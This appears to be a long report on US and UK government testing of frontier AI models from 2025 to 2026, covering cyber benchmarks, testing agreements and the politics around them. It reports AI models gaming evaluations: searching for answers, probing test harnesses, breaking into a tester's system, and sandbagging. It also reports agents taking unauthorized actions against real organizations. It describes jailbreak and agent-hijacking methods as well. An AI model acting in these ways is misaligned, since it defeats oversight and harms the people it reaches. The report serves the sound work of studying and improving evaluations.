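According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for a user, and kept attacking it after its release in July. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

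The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker who succeeded could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

This is good evidence that a small government team can find something the developer has missed, but it only partly supports testing *before* release. CAISI used the early access to learn how the system was built, and by OpenAI's account it found the attack later, when customers already had the product. If a rule had ended testers' access after 30 days, they might have missed it.

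UK AISI instead tested the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The work started in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In 2023 the British testers had mostly typed questions into a chat window. This time OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some refusals removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations, and could switch off individual defenses to examine the rest.

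The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response. Some of the flaws were mundane, such as configurations that let harmful material pass in or out without reaching the moderation system. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

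Both institutes attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards. Anthropic lists several attacks that worked. Testers could defeat an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, or broke them into harmless-looking fragments scattered through a longer text. Later they built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. Anthropic had let them see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether each change to an attack had helped.

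The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. For everything else, the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts. The companies chose what to reveal, and they mainly described problems they had fixed or were working on. Neither company mentions postponing a launch because of a government finding.

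### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-publicized work of the year was an evaluation, published on September 30, of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The work involved no agreement with a developer and needed none, because DeepSeek had already released the weights.

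NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models were behind American models in almost everything CAISI tested. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, which it rated DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In CAISI's simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

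DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. One American model delivered similar performance and cost 35 percent less to use on average. Yet downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's model weights directly rather than through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That is the right way to judge a model that anyone can download, but it means that any extra filters in the online service would not have improved DeepSeek's results.

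The comparison looks different if one separates the American models that companies keep on their own servers from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI gave away. NIST republished the scores in a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives them in percent for two hacking tests (CVE-Bench and Cybench) and one software-repair test (SWE-bench Verified).

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
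|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |

On hacking, DeepSeek's best model was much closer to gpt-oss than to GPT-5, and on software repair it beat gpt-oss by 12 points. Much of the American lead in these tests was therefore a lead of closed models over open ones. Lutnick emphasized the national comparison, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted."

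The numbers may be sound, but when the minister in charge uses a testing body's results to advertise domestic companies, that body will find it harder to persuade foreigners, or skeptical Americans, that it would be equally frank about a domestic failure. The technical staff were frank about their own tests, and later in the year NIST published examples of models cheating in CAISI's evaluations, for instance by searching the internet for the answers to Cybench challenges. This happened in at least 0.3 percent of attempts, too few to change the ranking above.

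### Why the voluntary part survived

In the United States in 2025, the voluntary agreements outlasted the legal duty created by the order, which is the opposite of what one would expect. There are at least three explanations.

The first explanation is that the industry wanted the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their 2024 reasons for cooperating, including free expert help. OpenAI later urged Congress to strengthen CAISI, "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump," as part of a single national system for frontier AI. Compulsory reporting, by contrast, required companies to hand over information and gave them little help in return. This explains why the companies stayed in the agreements, but not why an administration hostile to Biden's AI policy let them.

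Their small size may have helped the agreements survive. Order 14110 was famous, and Trump had campaigned against it. The memoranda were between a small office and two companies, and they appeared on no list of presidential documents. They would have ended only if someone at the Commerce Department had taken an interest. But small programs are also easy to cut, and this one had lost its director and had no statute to protect it. Obscurity therefore explains the agreements' survival in the first few weeks better than their survival through the whole year.

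The third explanation is that officials recast the work as national security. In 2024, NIST had presented the agreements as building on the Biden administration's policy. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed the same collaboration to a task Trump had set in the Action Plan. It also said that CAISI had been helping developers in this area "for the last year," although the plan was only two months old. The relabeling tied the program to the new administration, but it came in June and July, after the agreements had survived the months when they were most at risk.

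The explanations make the most sense in sequence. In January the agreements were too minor to attract attention, the companies did not want to leave, and by summer the administration had found its own use for the testers. This combination was fortunate, and a different president or a less cooperative company could have changed the outcome.

The Federation of American Scientists noted that members of both parties had introduced bills to give CAISI a statutory basis. Congress was still gathering ideas in January 2026, when the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) set out the agenda for a hearing on future legislation. Until a bill passed, a commerce secretary could probably close the center about as easily as Lutnick had renamed it.

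## April 2026: a model that finds software flaws, and how such abilities are tested

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that had found serious flaws in the software most of the world's computers run on. The announcement made testing models for hacking ability look much more urgent.

### Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had spent a few weeks using the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering, and it also worked out how to exploit many of them.

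Anthropic described three cases that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a video program, that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let outsiders confirm later what the company knew in April.

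Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It said it first had to improve the safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and would try new ones on a less risky model. It also expected others to develop similar capabilities before long, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners would pay once the free use ran out, so Anthropic also stood to earn money from the restricted release.

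The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the admission of about 150 more organizations. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so the number is better evidence of the model's ability than of how much safer software has become.

OpenAI launched a similar program, Daybreak, on May 11. *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.5 would handle general work, and a version for approved users would handle defensive jobs such as reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* explains that Daybreak extended Trusted Access for Cyber, an existing scheme that reserves some models for selected organizations.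 OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized access, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an August expansion of the partner program. Anthropic also moved toward graded access in October, when it introduced three levels for security professionals and placed the existing Glasswing members in one of them.

The head start was short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, a little over three months after the Glasswing announcement, and planned to publish its weights within days. It was clearly weaker than the best American models, but in one attempt out of ten it completed a simulated network attack that no model before Mythos Preview had finished. UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that restricts a model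 can therefore give defenders some months to repair their software, but probably not years.

### Why it changed minds in Washington

Axios attributed the White House's change of course on AI to models of this kind. One likely reason is that Mythos Preview had shown the danger was real, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told CAISI in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks." An official who distrusted predictions about AI could look at the patches that the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had issued.

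Government agencies also use the operating systems and browsers in which the model had found flaws. Anthropic itself connected these flaws to national security, listing China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the states behind attacks on civilian infrastructure and military readiness. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

Anthropic, a private company, had decided alone who would get the model first. American law did not require it to show the model to the government or to consult anyone about the list of partners. Anthropic had chosen cautiously, but the next developer might not. Order 14409, which followed in June, tied the government's request for early access to a classified test of cyber ability.

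Anthropic chose the examples in its announcement, so outsiders needed a way to compare the model with others under the same conditions. UK AISI had tested the model before the announcement and published its results the same month.

### Hacking puzzles

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system with a deliberate weakness. A model that finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag, so scoring is easy.

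UK AISI uses 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, from non-expert to expert, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, as UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks when the institute tested it soon afterwards, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to dig.watch. The ranking depends on the choice of Mythos score, so the safest conclusion is that the two models were about equally good at these tasks.

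The institute also uses the results to estimate a model's "time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Experts are timed on some of the tasks, and other experts estimate how long the rest would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which is less than a threefold increase in a year.

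Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* could not determine by how much. Its collection had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could show only that the model's ability exceeded what the tasks could measure.

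Models keep becoming too good for the tests that measure their hacking ability. In September 2026 OpenAI retired two of its own tests for this reason, including CVE-Bench, which CAISI had used a year earlier to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones.

### Simulated company networks

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder must explore a network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. Testers therefore build "cyber ranges," practice networks with a chain of weaknesses leading from the first foothold to the final target. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones," imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

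In April the institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts. It completed the whole attack in three and got through an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower," which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

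Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The model's name had not changed, but a government that had tested only the first version would have underestimated what the newer one could do.

The latest broad comparison is from July, when CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3. The table combines the results on The Last Ones.

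| Model | Published | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

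A model's result on one range can differ from its results across a whole set of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's cyber abilities similar overall to those of Opus 4.6, but it was five steps behind Opus 4.6 on the range The Last Ones.

### Unknown flaws in real software

In both kinds of test, someone has planted the weaknesses, so there is always a way in. The most demanding tests use real software, which the model must search without any guarantee that a way in exists.

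Some benchmarks use real flaws that the developers have already fixed. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for progress toward a working attack. In the July comparison, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code an attacker chooses, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

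Less than two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may overstate the model's ability, because the flaws are old enough for it to have read about them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

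OpenAI's security staff also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it but giving it no ideas. Astra found a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but on a version that lacked some of the protections ordinary users have. It took 12 more hours to produce an attack that worked on the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. On this and other evidence, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company's models. OpenAI released it broadly the same day, with stronger safeguards.

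An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on 226 challenges that use current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none of the seven in the top category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

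That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of using Astra to break into a hardened browser and operating system. The results may differ because OpenAI put more effort into its test. It set Astra to its highest level of reasoning, let it run up to 64 helper agents at once, and gave it more than a day. Two competent teams tested the same model and reached different conclusions about the ability that matters most, so a government relying on only one of them could have been badly misled.

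### Computing budgets and missing safeguards

A tester has to decide how long a model may work on a task before the attempt counts as a failure. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million for an attempt on a range. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest puzzles under the 2.5 million limit but solved it on every attempt with no limit.

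Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones as it approached 100 million tokens, and the institute expected that a larger token budget would have improved its results. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can choose its own budget. A score therefore depends on both the model and the budget, though people who quote scores usually leave out the latter.

Cyber testers normally remove the safeguards as well. CAISI and UK AISI disabled the filters on the closed American models in the Kimi K3 comparison, because testers cannot measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

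Removing safeguards makes testing more dangerous. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute ran seven models on two ranges without filters and with internet access, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Some of the agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. In four incidents that Anthropic found in its own evaluations, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

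### From a score to a danger

UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges have no security staff watching for intruders, none of the defensive software that many companies install, and no penalty for setting off alarms. It is building ranges with active defenders to find out.

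The tests also leave out things that would make an attack easier. Human hackers can steer a model away from dead ends and pick the weakest of many possible victims, whereas the model in a test gets only one target. A range score is probably a poor guide to the danger for a large bank and a fairly good one for a small firm that has neglected its updates. There are many more small firms than large banks, so the April result was bad news even on a cautious reading.

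### How much ten attempts can show

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because its choices are partly random, so testers repeat each test. Each attempt on a range takes time and computing power, and testers typically make ten.

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs. Its estimated success rate is 30 percent, but other rates could easily have produced the same result. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or more successes, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer. If the runs are independent and equally difficult, the interval extends from roughly 7 percent to 65 percent.

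For someone deciding on a release, those two figures describe very different models. If an attacker can make five attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 30 percent at a success rate of 7 percent per attempt, and over 99 percent at 65 percent.

More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. If the model had succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, the interval would have been about 21 to 40 percent. That is a third as wide, but it requires ten times as many runs, which could take 10 billion tokens at 100 million per run. Ten failures in ten runs are not very reassuring either, because a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would occasionally fail all ten.

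The same uncertainty affects comparisons. The older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6, but if both had a true success rate of 45 percent, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 10 on the same range in the first report and 3 out of 10 in the next. The evidence that the newer Mythos was better is stronger than these scores suggest, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the older version had failed to complete. The average number of steps completed is also useful because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

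A single success may justify a warning, but establishing how reliably a model succeeds takes much longer. When UK AISI examined how easily GPT-6 Astra could be monitored, it did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Models that cheat and models that notice

A model often does not do what the tester intended, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. CAISI had described cheating in its own evaluations in 2025. In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests. The institute defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, models commonly searched the internet for the solution,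 attacked a machine that was not the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, trying to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs, and Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8 percent. The true rates may be higher, since UK AISI used another AI model to search the records and it may have missed some cases. More capable models did not try to cheat more often, which suggests that how a company trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

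In one case, the testers had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes a result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. This review takes time and is hard to shorten, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A government with 30 days to test a model has to spend some of that time checking for cheating.

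A model that recognizes a test causes the opposite problem, because it might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Current models are well able to recognize tests. In April, UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

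OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. The company concluded that it would probably not reliably catch the model doing this secretly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, not that any model does so by choice. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. For now, cheating is better documented than sandbagging, but it is also easier to document because it leaves evidence, while a sandbagging model may just look weak.

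### Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can safely try out a model's instructions for making a pathogen, so testers mostly assess biological abilities by asking the model questions. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and on troubleshooting laboratory work. One test that OpenAI uses contains 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered 56 percent correctly, and a score of 31 percent would have been enough to beat about four-fifths of the virologists who took the test. To measure skill at designing something new, OpenAI uses harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. It set the passing marks for its newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary.

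The results need a lot of interpretation. A high score on a written test does not prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work. Refusals also affect the scores. On another set of questions Astra scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80 percent, but it had refused to answer many of them, and its score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Companies therefore have to use judgment. Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but fell short of its threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

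Biological findings are also harder to publish. A tester who finds a software flaw can tell the developer, wait for the repair and then reveal the details, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. There is no equivalent repair for a weakness in the human body, so a detailed account of which step a model helped with might remain useful to an attacker for decades. For this reason, OpenAI shares its biological attack scenarios only with selected outside reviewers. The test questions also have to stay private, because a model's score is meaningless if it saw the answers in training. The public can see a percentage and a company's verdict, but has much less to check them against than it does for cyber tests.

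## May 2026: three new agreements announced, then removed from the government's website

On Tuesday, May 5, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department's CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its existing agreements. By the end of that week, CAISI had removed the announcement from the web.

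### The terms

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release and do further assessments and research afterward. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

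Press coverage made some of these terms sound firmer than they were. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would be tested in classified environments, but the announcement said only that they could be. The word "frequently" describes what developers tend to do, not a requirement, and NIST did not write that the companies must submit every new model. The figure of 40 includes assessments of models already on sale, so it can't be used to work out how many tests took place before release.

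The renegotiated agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios that both were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs." NIST said the changes brought them into line with Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not specify what had changed. CAISI now had agreements with five of the leading American developers, but not with Meta.

Microsoft published its own account the same day, together with news of a similar agreement with UK AISI. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions joint work to test the company's frontier models, but mostly describes research on testing methods, such as shared datasets and procedures that other testers could repeat. It never mentions access before release, which was the main point of the government's announcement. The two texts are compatible, but someone who read only Microsoft's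 would have thought the agreement was mainly a research partnership.

CAISI left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements:

- the text of any of the five;
- how long before release CAISI receives a model, and how long it may keep testing;
- which models the agreements cover, and whether CAISI ever receives the weights;
- whether a developer has to delay a launch, fix the problem or even reply if a test goes badly;
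- how long the agreements last, and how either side can leave.

Britain has been more open about the same kind of arrangement, and has published its memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Even the legal form of the American agreements was unclear until Microsoft described its own, around September. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists a memorandum of understanding with CAISI and a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with NIST. The second is more formal than a memorandum. It is a standard federal contract under which a government laboratory and a company can share staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. Whether the other four developers have such a contract is not public.

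### Six days in May

On Monday, May 4, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models. On Tuesday, the day CAISI announced the agreements, Axios reported that the White House's cyber office was drafting a separate framework, under which the Pentagon would test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. That plan would give the military some of the work for which CAISI was presenting itself as the government's tester.

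Later that week Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, alarmed the industry by suggesting that new models might have to be proven safe before release, as drugs are. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). A lobbyist told Politico on Friday that "there is no clarity."

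CAISI took the announcement down that Friday, May 8. A source told Axios that staff were instructed to remove the page but given no explanation.

On May 11, Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found that the link led to an error message reading "Sorry, we cannot find that page." The link later redirected visitors to CAISI's website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. Two days later, Axios reported that both had declined to comment on the record about why the page was gone or whether the program was continuing.

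Removing the page did little to hide the agreements. NIST had already emailed the news to subscribers, and a copy of its bulletin was still online in June. Microsoft left its announcement up and still listed it on its responsible AI page in September.

### Did the agreements end?

Much of the reporting left it unclear whether the agreements had been ended or suspended, or whether only the announcement had been removed. Deleting a web page has no effect on a signed agreement. One side would presumably have to notify the other to end it. A suspension would be much harder for outsiders to detect, because the agreement would stay in force while the company stopped sending models or CAISI stopped testing them.

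The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* correctly says that the deletion did not necessarily mean the agreements were cancelled. But it also treats the redirect to the center's home page as a sign that the working relationship was intact. The redirect is weak evidence of that, because a web team would probably redirect a dead link there whatever had happened to the agreements.

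More useful evidence came in June, when Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reported that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally, although its freedom to publish was by then in doubt. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two senior White House officials to "continue to allow CAISI to perform its important mission." His letter describes the center as working with the leading AI companies. Budd evidently believed the program was still running, though the letter does not mention the three new agreements.

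Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the center's role who said in July that it was still testing frontier models. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model in June, days before the government forced the company to withdraw it. That suggests at least one of the renegotiated agreements was still working a month after the page came down.

Of the three new partners, only Microsoft has published good evidence that its agreement is in force. Its transparency report describes the collaboration with CAISI in the present tense, with no sign of an interruption. However, the report, like the company's announcement in May, focuses on research methods and doesn't show whether Microsoft has given CAISI an unreleased model. Google and xAI did not respond to Reuters in May, and neither appears to have said since then that its agreement is in force.

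The evidence shows only that the announcement was removed from the website. Microsoft's agreement very probably did not end, and there is no sign that any of the others did. It is harder to rule out that testing was quietly suspended at Google DeepMind or xAI, because so little about those agreements was ever public. As of November, the renamed center's home page still listed voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks, according to NIST, but did not show the May 5 announcement.

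### Who should do the testing?

*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, The Washington Post, May 11) is the fullest account of the dispute behind the removal. It cites two anonymous people who described an administration "sharply split" over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight." Many later articles repeat that phrase, so accounts that look independent often rely on this one report. Axios had its own source for the instruction to CAISI's staff, and someone in the industry also told Axios about a "tug-of-war" between Commerce and the security agencies.

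The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large center to evaluate new models within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed this, arguing that CAISI had already built a robust evaluation system and hired experts with advanced degrees, according to passages of the Post's report reproduced in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that they also feared companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon.

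The argument for the intelligence agencies was that they know more about hacking than anyone else in government. The NSA was already testing Mythos, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce. Uren took a similar view, noting that the NSA's expertise does not extend to biological and chemical weapons.

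The May 5 agreements already let evaluators from other agencies take part and supported classified testing, so the NSA could have had access without taking the work away from CAISI. That covers most of what Himes was asking for. The remaining disputes were over who would run the tests, who would decide what to do about the results, and whether companies would have a choice. A source told the Post that some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought testing needed to be mandatory. Commerce's program was voluntary, and the department had been pro-industry under Trump, so moving the tests out of Commerce could have meant closer scrutiny for developers.

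Commerce's worry about trust was reasonable. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its demands, and Anthropic had filed legal complaints against the designation. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a company in Anthropic's position might well prefer to give its unreleased models to a civilian agency. But the dispute had not yet harmed cooperation. The NSA was testing Mythos while it went on, and Himes did not think it had set back the intelligence agencies in the near term.

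Britain has avoided such a choice by keeping its testers in a civilian body with close ties to the intelligence services. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as interim director. Transformer, which reported the appointment, wrote that the British arrangement might not work in Washington, partly because the two governments operate so differently.

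David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, doubted that testing American models was the right priority. He told Fox Business that the "real issue" was Chinese and other models, which he said would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months. He wanted to use that time to strengthen American computer systems. Hassett retreated from the comparison with drugs and told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs."

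### Why the page came down

The government has never given an official reason for the removal. Uren, citing the Post, attributes it to "sensitivity" from the White House. The cyber director's office had the most obvious motive to object, because it was trying to set up a testing center elsewhere and the announcement strengthened CAISI, its rival. The announcement described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, responded by calling the center "the right institutional home" for this work.

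A more mundane explanation fits equally well. The White House was drafting an order on the same subject, and one of its officials told Axios that any policy announcement would "come directly from the President." CAISI's announcement looked very much like policy. After Hassett's remark frightened the industry, the White House may simply have wanted fewer signs of government vetting on official websites. This would explain why it had the page removed but, as far as anyone knows, left the agreements in place.

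Trump's trip to China, planned for the following week, may also have made officials cautious. An industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome of the summit before making final decisions on AI. That could explain a delay in new policy, but it is a weak reason to delete an announcement that was already public.

The Next Web also mentions officials' worries about foreign spies. Those worries are an objection to the testing itself, and removing a press release does not address them.

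The turf battle and the wish to control the message probably both contributed. CAISI was in a poor position to resist either. Its director, Chris Fall, was new because the White House had removed Fall's predecessor after four days.

### A reversal without an election

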